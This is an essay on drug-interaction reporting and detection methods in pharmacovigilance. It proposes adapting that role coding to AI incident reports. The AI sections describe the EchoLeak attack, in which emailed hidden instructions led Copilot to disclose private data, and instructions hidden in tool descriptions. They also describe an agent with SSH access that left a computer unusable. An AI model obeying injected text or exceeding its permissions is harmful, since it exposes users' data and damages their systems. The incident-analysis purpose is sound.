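From January 2008 to April 2024, Switzerland contributed 1,159 usable interaction reports to the WHO's global database and Austria contributed 340. Swiss reports more often described a mechanism or a measurable effect, such as acute kidney injury (5.8%), a particular disturbance on a heart tracing (3.7%) or a raised drug level (3.0%). Austrian reports more often described symptoms, such as delirium (1.0%), agitation (0.9%) or dizziness (0.8%). The Swiss detail is more useful to an assessor because a raised level of one drug suggests that another drug slowed its breakdown, as valproic acid does with lamotrigine, whereas dizziness could come from either drug or neither.

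Rainer and colleagues also regard some Austrian combinations of drug and reaction as pharmacologically inconsistent, for example gastrointestinal bleeding with pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. I'm not convinced by this example. They counted drugs and reactions that appeared in the same report, and doctors often prescribe pantoprazole to patients at risk of stomach bleeding. Pantoprazole might also contribute to bleeding by interacting with another drug. In Veneto, the most frequent interacting combination was warfarin with a drug of pantoprazole's class.

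The comparison can't establish that specialists caused the gap. It includes only reports that already had a MedDRA term for a drug interaction, so it can't show how many interactions either country missed. Switzerland may have received more reports of every kind. The data also don't record whether a specialist worked on a given report. Swiss numbers varied from 7 to 199 a year, which would be surprising if the main cause were a fairly stable system of specialists.

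The Austrian and Swiss reports may also differ in content because consumers, who tend to describe symptoms, sent 20% of the Austrian reports and 5% of the Swiss ones. Rainer and colleagues accept that they found only an association, and call for further research on specialist involvement.

### Interactions among three or more drugs

In France, pharmacologists at 31 regional centers evaluate every report. They decide whether the reaction came from an interaction and which drugs were involved, so the French figures reflect their judgment more than the original reporter's.

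*Spontaneous Reports of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions Resulting From Drug–Drug Interactions* (Létinier, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) found 3,303 serious interaction cases in the French database for 2012 to 2016. In 1,178 of them (36%), the pharmacologists had identified three or more drugs as part of the interaction. Methods that examine one pair at a time, such as the Drug Interaction Probability Scale, are poorly suited to such cases. The study doesn't establish how the drugs in these cases acted on one another, and Létinier and colleagues say they are still developing methods for that.

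Interactions made up only 2.1% of all French reports, even though pharmacologists assessed them. The Croatian panel, which searched specifically for interactions, found them in 4.5% of all the reports its agency had received. The two countries' reports differ too much for a strict comparison, but Létinier and colleagues also think their figure is low, and suggest that the centers may not code every interaction they see.

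When the centers coded an interaction, they did not always use the same field. Of 4,027 serious and non-serious interaction cases, 3,409 had "interaction" as the type of reaction. The researchers found the other 618 (15%) only because at least one drug was tagged as interacting, so a search by reaction type alone would have missed them. The Swiss-Austrian comparison relied on a reaction term, so it may have missed some cases too.

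### Why reporters miss interactions

Whether reporters recognize an interaction seems to depend mostly on how familiar it is. In Veneto, they recognized 78% of the interactions between warfarin and aspirin and 67% of those between aspirin and clopidogrel, but none of those between warfarin and omeprazole. Warfarin, aspirin and clopidogrel all interfere with clotting, so a doctor whose patient is bleeding will readily suspect any of them. Omeprazole treats excess stomach acid, and a doctor who hasn't read about its effect on warfarin has little reason to suspect it.

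The pattern is similar worldwide. A thesis on the WHO database, *Drug interaction surveillance using individual case safety reports*, found that reporters note a suspected interaction much more often when it is already known. Of the 123 combinations that reporters most often coded as interacting, 113 were already in the medical literature. The interacting role is therefore least reliable for new interactions, where it would be most valuable, so statistical searches for them must also include drugs reported in other roles.

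The order in which a patient starts the drugs can also mislead the reporter. In the epilepsy case, the newly added lamotrigine is the obvious suspect, while the valproic acid the patient has long taken looks harmless.

Some reactions also have many other explanations. Bleeding accounted for 40% of the reaction types in the serious French cases, kidney failure for 8% and disturbed heart rhythms for 4%. Létinier and colleagues suspect that doctors often attribute the last two to disease. They also suggest that prescribers may be reluctant to report a harmful combination they could be responsible for. This could help explain why hospital and other specialists sent 73% of the serious reports and general practitioners only 4%, although patients with serious reactions usually end up in hospital anyway. Bleeding, the best-known interaction, makes up so much of the data that it is harder to believe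 their further suggestion that doctors don't bother to report well-known interactions.

Reports often lack the facts needed to recognize an interaction. *Indirect and Direct 65+ Patient Reporting*, a study of reactions to anti-inflammatory painkillers, found that people who aren't health professionals list more reactions than professionals do but fewer drugs, and nobody can suspect an interaction with a drug that isn't listed. According to *Drug interactions with apixaban*, reports in the WHO database often lack the dates on which patients started or stopped a drug. Without those dates, an assessor can't tell when two drugs were first in the body together.

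Better access to interaction databases would probably help reporters recognize interactions. Mirošević Skvrce and colleagues name poor access as a likely reason for the low recognition rate in Croatia. A dedicated field on the form isn't enough, since the Croatian and Italian forms both had one and most reporters still missed the interaction.

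## How are interactions found across thousands of reports?

A doctor who blames only lamotrigine for a rash may still list valproic acid as a concomitant. If rashes make up a much larger share of the reports that list both drugs than of the reports that list either one without the other, the combination is worth investigating, even if no reporter suspected it. This comparison works only if reporters list the second drug, which is a good reason to record concomitant drugs.

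### Four groups of reports

The database leaves out patients who took a drug without trouble, so analysts compare shares of reports. If 5% of the reports on one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports on all other drugs, liver failure is disproportionately common in that drug's reports. Regulators and drug companies routinely use this comparison, called disproportionality analysis, to find side effects of single drugs.

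For an interaction, the analyst sorts the reports into four groups, according to whether they list neither drug, only drug A, only drug B, or both. An invented example:

| Drugs in the report | Share of reports with the reaction (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 1% |
| A only | 3% |
| B only | 4% |
| Both | 8% |

The last figure is the highest, but that alone doesn't show an interaction, because someone who takes two harmful drugs runs the risks of both even if neither drug affects the other. The analyst has to compare the 8% with a baseline, the share expected if the drugs did not interact. Analysts commonly calculate this baseline in one of two ways.

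Drug A alone raises the share from 1% to 3%, and drug B alone raises it from 1% to 4%. The additive baseline adds the increases of 2 and 3 percentage points to the original 1%, so the expected share with both drugs is 6%. The multiplicative baseline multiplies the original 1% by 3 and by 4, so the expected share is 12%.

The same reports show the drugs doing more harm together than expected under the additive baseline (8% observed against 6%) and less than expected under the multiplicative baseline (8% against 12%). A statistical "interaction" is only a departure from the chosen baseline, and it doesn't establish that one drug affected the other in the body.

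### Why drug safety analysts usually add

Norén, Sundberg and colleagues (2007) argue in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* for adding the drugs' separate risks to estimate the risk expected if they don't interact. They draw on a 1980 paper in which the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and others argue that absolute differences in risk matter more than relative ones, for public health and for the individual patient.

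The invented figures show why, if we treat them as real risks. Suppose 1,000 patients take only A and another 1,000 take only B. We would expect 30 + 40 = 70 reactions. If instead 1,000 patients take both drugs and the other 1,000 take neither, we would expect 80 + 10 = 90. Keeping the drugs apart prevents 20 reactions, which is worth knowing even though there is no excess over the multiplicative baseline. If the risk with both drugs were 6%, we would expect 70 reactions either way.

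Multiplying also sets a very high threshold when a reaction is rare without the drugs. *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database* (Thakrar, Grundschober and Doessegger, 2007) examines cisapride, a drug for stomach problems, and the antibiotic erythromycin. Erythromycin slows the breakdown of cisapride, and together they can cause torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. In FDA's data, this reaction made up 0.2 of every 1,000 reports with neither drug, 2.7 with erythromycin alone, 6.2 with cisapride alone and 22 with both. Adding predicts 8.7 per 1,000, so 22 is a clear excess. Multiplying predicts about 84, which makes a well-known and potentially fatal interaction look like a protective effect.

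Thakrar and colleagues tried both baselines on four known interactions and four pairs with no known interaction. The additive model flagged all four known interactions. The multiplicative model flagged one clearly and one at borderline significance. Neither model flagged any of the other four pairs. Eight pairs are too few to establish either model's accuracy, but we would expect this difference between the models from the arithmetic. Thakrar and colleagues still see a use for the multiplicative model, because a pair that exceeds its higher baseline is a stronger signal.

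### The Omega measure

Norén and colleagues used the additive baseline to build a measure called Omega (Ω) for the WHO database. It compares O, the observed number of reports that list both drugs and the reaction, with E, the number expected if the drugs don't interact.

To get E, the analyst first turns the share in each of the other three groups into odds, which here means the number of reports with the reaction for every report without it. A share of 4%, for example, gives odds of 4/96. Then:

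- expected odds = odds with A only + odds with B only − odds with neither
- expected share = expected odds / (1 + expected odds)
- E = expected share × number of reports that list both drugs
- Ω = log₂ [(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

The formula subtracts the background odds once because the odds for A and for B both include them. If a drug's odds are lower than the background odds, the analyst uses the background odds instead, so that an apparently protective drug doesn't lower the expected count. The formula adds odds rather than shares because extra reports of a reaction also increase the total number of reports, so the shares don't add exactly.

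Suppose 1,000 reports in the invented example list both drugs, and 80 of those mention the reaction. The expected share is 5.9%, E is 58.8, and Ω is log₂(80.5/59.3), or 0.44. Each whole unit of Ω is a doubling, so 0.44 means about 1.4 times as many reports as expected. A combination is usually flagged only if the lower end of the 95% interval around Ω is above zero. Here it is about 0.12, so the combination is flagged. With only 100 reports on both drugs and 8 reactions, the shares would be the same, but the lower end would be about −0.6 and the combination would not be flagged.

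The two 0.5s are the shrinkage term, which pulls Ω toward zero when the counts are small. If there is one report and the expected count is 0.01, the plain ratio is 100, which looks alarming even though it rests on a single patient. With shrinkage, the ratio is 1.5/0.51, or about 3. For the antihistamine terfenadine taken with the antifungal drug ketoconazole, 5 of the 27 reports mentioned ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the expected count was about 0.26. Shrinkage cuts that ratio from about 19 to about 7, which is still high enough to be flagged. The value 0.5 has no theoretical basis. Norén and colleagues chose it because, in the WHO data, it was just enough to stop the method from flagging groups of fewer than three reports.

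Their best example of why the baseline matters is cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, taken with gemfibrozil, which also lowers blood fats. The reaction is rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. The danger of this pair was already known, since cerivastatin's instructions ruled out gemfibrozil from the day cerivastatin went on sale.

| Drugs in the report | Share with rhabdomyolysis |
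|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| Gemfibrozil only | 4% |
| Cerivastatin only | 25% |
| Both | 76% |

The additive baseline predicts 27%, or about 390 of the 1,431 reports on the pair. The actual number was 1,084 (76%), which gives an Ω of 1.47. Logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies odds, in effect predicts about 94%. The actual 76% is below that, so the result is a negative interaction, and the method is of little use for finding interactions like this one.

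### How well the methods do in tests

Any such method needs a reasonable number of reports. In *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*, Jung and Jung (2024) compared six methods on artificial databases they had generated, so they knew which interactions were real. In one set of simulations, the true risk with both drugs was five times the risk with either drug alone or neither. When the data contained an average of 1.5 reports of the reaction with both drugs, Omega detected the interaction 9% of the time. With 6 reports it did so 58% of the time, and with 51 reports every time. When there was no interaction on the additive scale, Omega raised a false alarm at most 5.5% of the time. Omega and a similar chi-square test performed best overall.

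Real data are harder to use for testing, because someone has to decide which interactions are real. *Improved Detection Criteria for Detecting Drug-Drug Interaction Signals Using the Proportional Reporting Ratio* (Noguchi, Aoyama and colleagues, 2020) reports that Omega was 88% accurate on Japanese reports of a severe skin reaction. The study had no independent list of true interactions, so it counted a pair as true if three other statistical methods had flagged it. The 88% therefore measures how often Omega agrees with similar methods, which could all be wrong about the same pairs.

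*Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation* (Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed, 2023) used a much better reference set, with 4,455 interactions from medical reference works and 4,544 combinations as negative examples. It applied three methods to 9.2 million FDA reports and ignored the role codes. Its main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true interaction above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

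| Method | AUC for single medical terms | AUC for groups of related terms |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Interaction Signal Score | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Linear model with an additive baseline | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Omega performed best of the three, but only modestly better than chance. The additive linear model did no better than chance here, although the same type of model got all eight of Thakrar and colleagues' examples right.

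The choice of test cases also changed the scores. When Kontsioti and colleagues restricted the test to reactions that European regulators class as inherently serious and often due to medicines, the AUC of all three methods rose by 0.07 to 0.10. When they used only the most common reactions, it fell by 0.02 to 0.04. Some restrictions raised one method's score and lowered another's. Researchers who test their own new method on a few dozen familiar interactions can therefore get an inflated score without meaning to.

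Statistical flags require a lot of follow-up work. *A Feasibility Study of Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Detection in Regular Pharmacovigilance* (Hult, Sartori and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at the WHO's monitoring center in Uppsala, where researchers searched 13.6 million reports. They combined Omega with other evidence, such as whether the reporter had suspected an interaction and whether the same liver enzymes handle both drugs. They then filtered out most of the interactions already in reference works, reactions that weren't serious, and combinations with more than 30 reports. A team of 21 specialists spent eight days on what remained.

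They assessed 407 pairs of drugs. Despite the filters, 157 turned out to be known interactions. The team closed another 232, mostly for weak evidence or because each drug could cause the reaction alone, and set 8 aside to wait for more reports. Ten pairs went on to a detailed assessment, and three of those became published signals:

- the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and the blood pressure drug enalapril, with acute kidney injury
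- the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor, with rhabdomyolysis
- the antipsychotic quetiapine and valproic acid, with muscle damage and reduced consciousness

That is a yield of 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for ordinary disproportionality analysis of single drugs at the same center and 3.1% for a more refined single-drug method. Hult and colleagues think the yield may be lower because the question is harder. In all ten pairs, at least one drug was already known to cause the reaction by itself, so the assessors needed details that most reports lack. The rosuvastatin case was persuasive because three patients had taken the drug for months or years without complaint until a doctor added ticagrelor.

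The trial showed that this kind of search can find new interactions, but it did not measure how many the search misses. It is also weaker evidence than it seems that the search can find interactions no reporter noticed, because the search relied mostly on reports that listed both drugs as suspected or interacting. In all three published signals, some reporters had already said they suspected an interaction.

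### What happens when concomitant drugs count

Including or excluding concomitant drugs can decide the result. The clearest example involves single drugs rather than interactions. Many antidepressants slightly raise the risk of bleeding, especially those that block the reuptake of serotonin, which platelets need for clotting. Other kinds of research had established this, but disproportionality analysis had not shown it.

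In *Risk of Bleeding Associated With Antidepressants* (2021), Zeiss, Connemann and colleagues suspected that the role codes were the cause, because a doctor who doesn't know about this effect may list the antidepressant only as a concomitant. They therefore ran the analysis twice on 18.7 million reports in the WHO database, for 25 antidepressants. They calculated the reporting odds ratio, which is the odds of bleeding in reports on the drug divided by the odds in all other reports. They counted a signal if the whole 95% interval was above 1.

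| Type of bleeding | Signals, suspect or interacting only | Signals, any role | Signals, any role, without reports that list anti-clotting drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bleeding | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Stomach and bowel | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Upper digestive tract | 2 | 8 | 7 |

(The 9 omits nortriptyline, although its interval in the study's own table is also above 1.)

The odds ratio for citalopram and bleeding in the upper digestive tract rose from 1.61 to 2.51 when the analysis included concomitant drugs as well as suspect ones, so relying on reporters' judgments about which drugs to suspect had hidden much of a real effect.

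Counting concomitant drugs recovers effects that reporters overlooked, but it also picks up drugs they were right not to suspect. Mirtazapine had the highest odds ratio for the upper digestive tract, 3.05, but it doesn't block serotonin reuptake. People on mirtazapine may be older or sicker than average, or take more drugs that cause bleeding.

The last column of the table shows a test for competition bias. Anti-clotting drugs cause so much bleeding that their reports raise the share of bleeding reports in the whole database. This masks an antidepressant's small effect, which looks normal by comparison. To correct for this, Zeiss and colleagues removed every report that listed an anti-clotting drug and calculated again. This made little difference overall, although duloxetine's value for all bleeding rose from 0.97 to 1.07 and became a signal. They cite an earlier study in which the same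 step uncovered bleeding signals for prednisone and two other drugs.

The small overall difference may be the net result of two larger effects that partly cancel out. Removing the reports ends the masking, which raises the odds ratios. It also removes patients who were taking an antidepressant but bled because of an anti-clotting drug, which lowers the ratios. Mirtazapine's ratio for stomach and bowel bleeding fell from 1.41 to 1.10, and its signal disappeared.

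Researchers still differ in which roles they count. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* (2025) counts suspect, interacting and concomitant drugs, while the Japanese study of skin reactions counted only suspect drugs. Two studies of the same pair could disagree for this reason alone. It seems sensible to run the analysis both ways, as Zeiss and colleagues did, and to look closely at any pair that appears in only one set of results.

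### Guilt by co-prescription

A harmless drug can look dangerous if doctors often prescribe it with a dangerous one. Suppose, in another invented example, that bleeding appears in 10% of reports that list drug X and in 2% of those that don't. Drug Y has no effect on bleeding, but half of the reports on Y also list X. Bleeding will appear in 6% of the reports on Y, three times the share in reports without X.

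Sorting the reports into four groups solves this problem. Bleeding appears in the normal 2% of reports with Y but not X, and in 10% of reports with both drugs, the same as with X alone, so Y does not raise the rate. But the four groups cover only two drugs. If doctors tend to add X when a patient is already taking both Y and Z, bleeding will be common in reports that list Y and Z together and rare in reports that list only one of them. This looks like an interaction between Y and Z, even though X caused all the extra bleeding.

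When Norén and colleagues ran Omega on the entire WHO database, it flagged 14,927 combinations of two drugs and a reaction. Ten of the 20 strongest came from a single series of 25 reports of strabismus (misaligned eyes), all involving the same five drugs: two local anesthetics, two antibiotics and an enzyme that helps an anesthetic spread. Five drugs make ten possible pairs, so this one series produced ten apparent interactions. Even if one of the five drugs caused the strabismus, Omega couldn't identify which.

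Such pairs are common in the results of these searches. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) describes one method for which 57% of a sample of flagged combinations consisted of drugs that doctors are known to give together or use for the same condition. In 30% of the sample, the supposed reaction was something the drugs were prescribed to treat. Joint prescription doesn't rule out an interaction, since drugs can only interact if the same patient takes them, but it does make an unexplained flag weak evidence. *Drug interactions with apixaban* analyzed 1,617 flagged combinations involving that anti-clotting drug in the WHO database, and about two-thirds had no known explanation. Some of those may be newly discovered interactions, but many were probably flagged only because the drugs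 are often prescribed together.

Some researchers respond with stricter rules. *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors with CDK4/6 inhibitors*, a 2026 study of breast cancer drugs, accepts a signal only if four models agree, including Omega and a multiplicative one. This will reduce false alarms, but the rule would also have rejected cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, because the multiplicative model finds no excess for that pair. Even when the models agree, a third drug could have distorted all their results, because all four include only the same two drugs. Some researchers have tried a better remedy, a regression that includes many drugs at once, but it can still adjust only for drugs listed in the reports.

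### What the reports leave out

No statistical method can make up for the missing count of people who took the drugs. The 76% for cerivastatin and gemfibrozil is a share of reports, and the share of patients who had muscle damage must have been far lower. A share also depends on everything else that people report. If a combination doubled the risk of every reaction, each reaction's share would stay the same and Omega would not detect the interaction. Publicity also leads doctors to report a reaction more often. Norén and colleagues point out that their formula still works if people over-report a particular drug or a particular reaction, but not necessarily if they over-report a particular pair. And nobody can test for an interaction by randomly assigning patients to the four groups, as a developer could with runs of an AI system.

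Duplicates are another danger, because a doctor and a company may both report the same patient. Three reports can be enough to flag a rare pair of drugs, and all three could describe one person. Thakrar and colleagues thought duplicates were unlikely to bias the results, since they increase the total as well as the number of reactions, and that may be true for common drugs. Norén and colleagues removed suspected duplicates before their search, but the 25 strabismus reports fell just short of the threshold for removal. The team also traced three of the strongest signals for cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, including depression and heart block, to some 600 very similar reports from one law firm. Those reports described different patients, but they were hardly independent evidence because they came from the same source.

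Sometimes the search flagged two drugs that patients had not taken together. For example, it linked the painkiller celecoxib and the antidepressant citalopram to "drug abuse". When Norén and colleagues read the reports, they found that pharmacies had confused the brand names, Celebrex and Celexa, and dispensed one instead of the other. If reporters had been able to mark the prescribed drug as not administered, an analyst could have excluded it.

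The opposite error, a missing drug, is harder to detect. If a patient on cerivastatin and gemfibrozil has muscle damage and the report lists only cerivastatin, the case is counted under cerivastatin alone instead of under both drugs. The observed count for the pair falls and the expected share rises, and both changes make the interaction look weaker. Some of the 25% for cerivastatin alone may have come from such reports. When a reaction is very rare without the drugs, the error distorts the multiplicative baseline most, because that baseline multiplies the inflated figure.

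## Which parts of an AI system could be given roles?

Medicines come in separate packages, each with a name, manufacturer and batch number, so a doctor can usually list what a patient took. The parts of an AI system are harder to tell apart, and several companies may own them. A reporter can give a role only to a part that can be identified separately, and the role is far more useful if someone can later change that part and see whether the behavior changes.

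### The causes of AI agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. It draws on accident investigation methods, including an aviation scheme that traces the causes of a pilot's mistake back to supervision and company practice.

| Group | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | The scaffold's security scanner misses a malicious instruction |
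| Contextual factors | Task, tools, information | A limit on requests keeps a support agent from a customer's order history, so it gives generic advice |
| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making and action | A coding agent overlooks existing code and plans to write a duplicate |

System factors stay the same from one use to the next and make a class of failures more likely. Contextual factors depend on where and how someone uses the agent, and set off a particular failure. Cognitive errors result from the other factors and come just before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for visible flaws in an agent's output or behavior, and don't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

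Cognitive errors don't correspond to parts of a system, because nobody can remove a misunderstanding and leave the rest in place. Their equivalent in a drug report would be a reaction, such as dizziness before a fall. They are still worth recording because similar errors can point to a shared weakness.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a since-fixed security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private information without any action by the user. The system factor was a scaffold that failed to catch the malicious text coming in or the confidential data going out. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error may have been that the model mistook the hidden instructions for a user request, or that it recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Public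 information didn't settle which, so an outsider assigning role codes could reasonably have marked the email, the scaffold and the model as suspect.

Ezell and colleagues warn that system and context can be hard to separate. Their example is the reward function, the rule that scores a model's behavior during training. It belongs to the system, but it also expresses the goal of a task. If it rewards the wrong thing, a developer could redesign the function or explain the task better. They advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a fix, or both.

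That is sensible advice for a single investigation, but in a database it could lead two investigators to file the same fault under different headings. This is less likely with a list of parts. A reward function used in fine-tuning goes under fine-tuning, whichever remedy the developer prefers. The framework also treats a badly worded system prompt as a system factor, but a conflict between the system prompt and the user's prompt as a contextual one. With role codes, a reporter who suspected such a conflict would code both prompts as interacting.

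### How a report could identify each part

| Part | What identifies it | Usual owner | Can someone remove or swap it? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer's internal name and date | Developer | Swap only | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Fine-tuning | Product name and dated version | Developer, sometimes also a customer | Usually only by swapping the whole model | Whoever did the training |
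| System prompt | Date, or a fingerprint computed from the text | Developer or deployer | Both | Its owner, or anyone if the owner publishes it |
| Scaffold | Software version and settings | Developer, deployer or another company | Mostly swap | Its owner, or anyone if the code is public |
| Tools | Name, version and permissions | Often another company | Both | Partly the deployer, the user and the tool's provider |
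| User input | The text or file, and the time | User | Both, though removing it may leave no task | The user and whoever keeps the logs |

A product name alone is often too vague to identify a model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one from September 10, 2026 and one from October 17. Their names differ only by the suffix "1017", but the October version scored 78.1% on the nonprofit's ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test and the September version 72.9%. A system may also contain several models, such as one that writes answers and another that checks them, and each would need its own entry in a case report.

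### The base model and fine-tuning

The base model and its fine-tuning usually end up in a single set of weights. The closest comparison is a tablet with two active ingredients. In a drug report, such a tablet is one product with one role, and both ingredients can be named without giving each its own role code. Separate codes for the base model and the fine-tuning would suggest that the reporter could tell their effects apart, which most reporters can't.

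The developer can often separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the base model, because it may still have the base model and several intermediate versions. After comparing them, it could code the base model and the fine-tuning separately. Outsiders could make the same comparison if the developer has published both the base and fine-tuned models. Some fine-tuning methods keep their changes in a small file that loads on top of the original weights. Such a file is more like a separate pill, since someone can remove it without changing the original model.

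Roles are also harder to assign when more than one company has trained the model. A developer may fine-tune a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and a customer may then fine-tune it again on its own documents. If the model stops refusing, both companies' training belongs in the report, because the customer's changes may have weakened the developer's. Ezell and colleagues' categories separate training data from learning methods, but the base model and every round of fine-tuning involve both, so the categories don't distinguish the developer's training from the customer's.

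Unlike a drug, the model is also present in every case. A patient can stop taking lamotrigine, but an AI agent can't act without a model, so an investigator can only substitute another model and see whether the behavior stops. If it does, the result shows that the two models differ in that situation, which is a narrower finding than a successful dechallenge. The result may also depend on the replacement, since a weaker model might behave safely only because it can't carry out the task.

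The same limitation affects searches across many reports. The four-group method for drug interactions needs reports that list neither drug, but every AI report would list a model. Analysts would have to compare one model with others, and the result could depend on which models they chose for the comparison.

### The system prompt

The system prompt is the part that most resembles a separate drug. It is a distinct piece of text that its owner can edit, remove or restore without changing the weights, and a change can take effect at the next request.

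The system prompt's version is less obvious, since a deployer may edit the text without numbering the new version. A date would identify it if only one prompt was in use that day. A fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the text does, would be more reliable and could go in a public report without disclosing the prompt. Some companies disclose the text anyway. Ezell and colleagues quote a line that Anthropic added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt in September 2024, about how to answer questions on news from after the model's training data ended. Developers who connect to a model directly may use no system prompt at all, and a report should record that too.

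The bigger difference from drugs is that parts of an AI system can be hidden from the user. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. A user who saw one of those replies had no way to know about the change and might well have suspected the model. A doctor can also suspect the wrong medicine, but can normally ask the patient what they were taking.

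### Why the scaffold needs its own row

ARC Prize's tests show that a scaffold can change a result as much as a new model can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI into simple games without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

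GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The gap was even wider for some other models:

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Switching GPT-6.2 Astra from that harness to the adapter added almost 30 points with no change to the weights. The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on the standard harness, with 81.2%. In ARC Prize's results list, Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, and GPT-6.2 has 100%.

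That list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry and omits the harness, so a reader could easily credit the model with the whole 92-point gain from GPT-5.6 (7.78% in July 2026) to GPT-6 (99.95% in September). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the 7.8% to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. If that was the same standard harness on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the like-for-like gain is about 55 points.

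The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The harness accounts for the last 37 points, but GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 without it. A report that lists only the model or only the harness would give that part too much credit or blame.

OpenAI had already made a similar comparison, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In July 2026, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, it ran the model with retained reasoning and with summaries of older text. In one game, Sol solved all six levels on OpenAI's harness, whereas no leading model had got past the first level on the official one.

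The scaffold's owner can also be someone other than the model's developer. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues present Schema, a scaffold that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% on ARC Prize's harness. The comparison somewhat favors Schema because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, but these reruns are unlikely to explain the 82-point gap.

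These figures show that the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" doesn't fully describe what produced a result, and the same would be true if the result were a deleted database. But they all measure how well a model plays games, so they don't show that scaffolds change the rate of misbehavior by similar amounts. A useful scaffold entry would include the main settings as well as the name, because OpenAI changed two settings at once and the combined score can't show which mattered more.

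### Tools

A deployer can usually remove one tool and keep the others, so tools fit a drug-style list fairly well. Each entry would need the tool's name, version and permissions. One user gave an agent access to a computer through SSH, a standard way of controlling a machine remotely, and the agent made changes that left the computer unusable. With permission only to read files, it could not have made those changes.

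Unlike a medicine that a patient never took, a tool that an agent never used, such as an email account, can still affect its behavior. The scaffold often puts a description of each available tool into the model's prompt, and Ezell and colleagues note that an attacker can hide instructions in such a description. The model can then follow those instructions without calling the tool. A tool should therefore count as present if its description was in the prompt, and the report should state separately whether the agent used it.

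Information about tools is also split among several parties. The deployer may have a log of every request, while the tool's provider may know about a fault on its servers. The user may be the only one who knows which accounts they connected or which browser settings they chose. A report from any one of them could leave out the tool that contributed to the behavior.

### User input and other people's text

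Under ICH's rules, food and alcohol never get a role code. That rule fits user input better than the rule for drugs does. User input has no manufacturer or version, and the exact words may never occur again, so a database could not count them as it counts a product. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice after a long, leading conversation, the report could code the model as interacting and describe the conversation in the narrative.

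The comparison works less well when the user asked for the harm. Someone who tells an agent to write scam emails contributes more to the harm than a glass of wine contributes to a patient's drowsiness. If user input were never coded, every suspect in the database would belong to a company. But every output depends on some input, so an analyst would learn very little if all input were coded as interacting.

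One workable compromise is to give a row only to text that can recur and to leave one-off wording in the narrative. People copy some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) from one another, and many agents may visit the same malicious web page. A reporter could identify such text by its fingerprint or address, and an analyst could look for it in other reports.

The report would also have to separate what the user wrote from text that came from elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues place both under "information". In EchoLeak, however, an attacker emailed the malicious text to a mailbox that Copilot could read, and the user had done nothing wrong. If the report recorded that email as user input, the user would look like a suspect.

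### Text that is no longer in use

A model can work only with the text in its context, which the scaffold supplies for the current step. In a long task, early instructions may drop out of the context. A dropped instruction resembles a drug that the patient stopped taking before the reaction. ICH allows such a drug to be listed as a suspect but not as a concomitant.

A drug leaves the body gradually, while text that drops out of the context stops having a direct effect at once. The text can still have an indirect effect through a file the agent wrote or an email it sent while the text was there. If the scaffold summarizes an hour of conversation in a paragraph, the instruction "ask before deleting anything" may survive, weaken or disappear. Similarly, the body can turn a drug into another substance with its own effects. The report would need to include both the summary and the original instruction.

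Some systems save notes to memory and load them in later sessions. If the scaffold loads a note from March in a November session, the note is in use during that session, so it can be a concomitant or a suspect despite its age. The note has no role if the scaffold never loads it.

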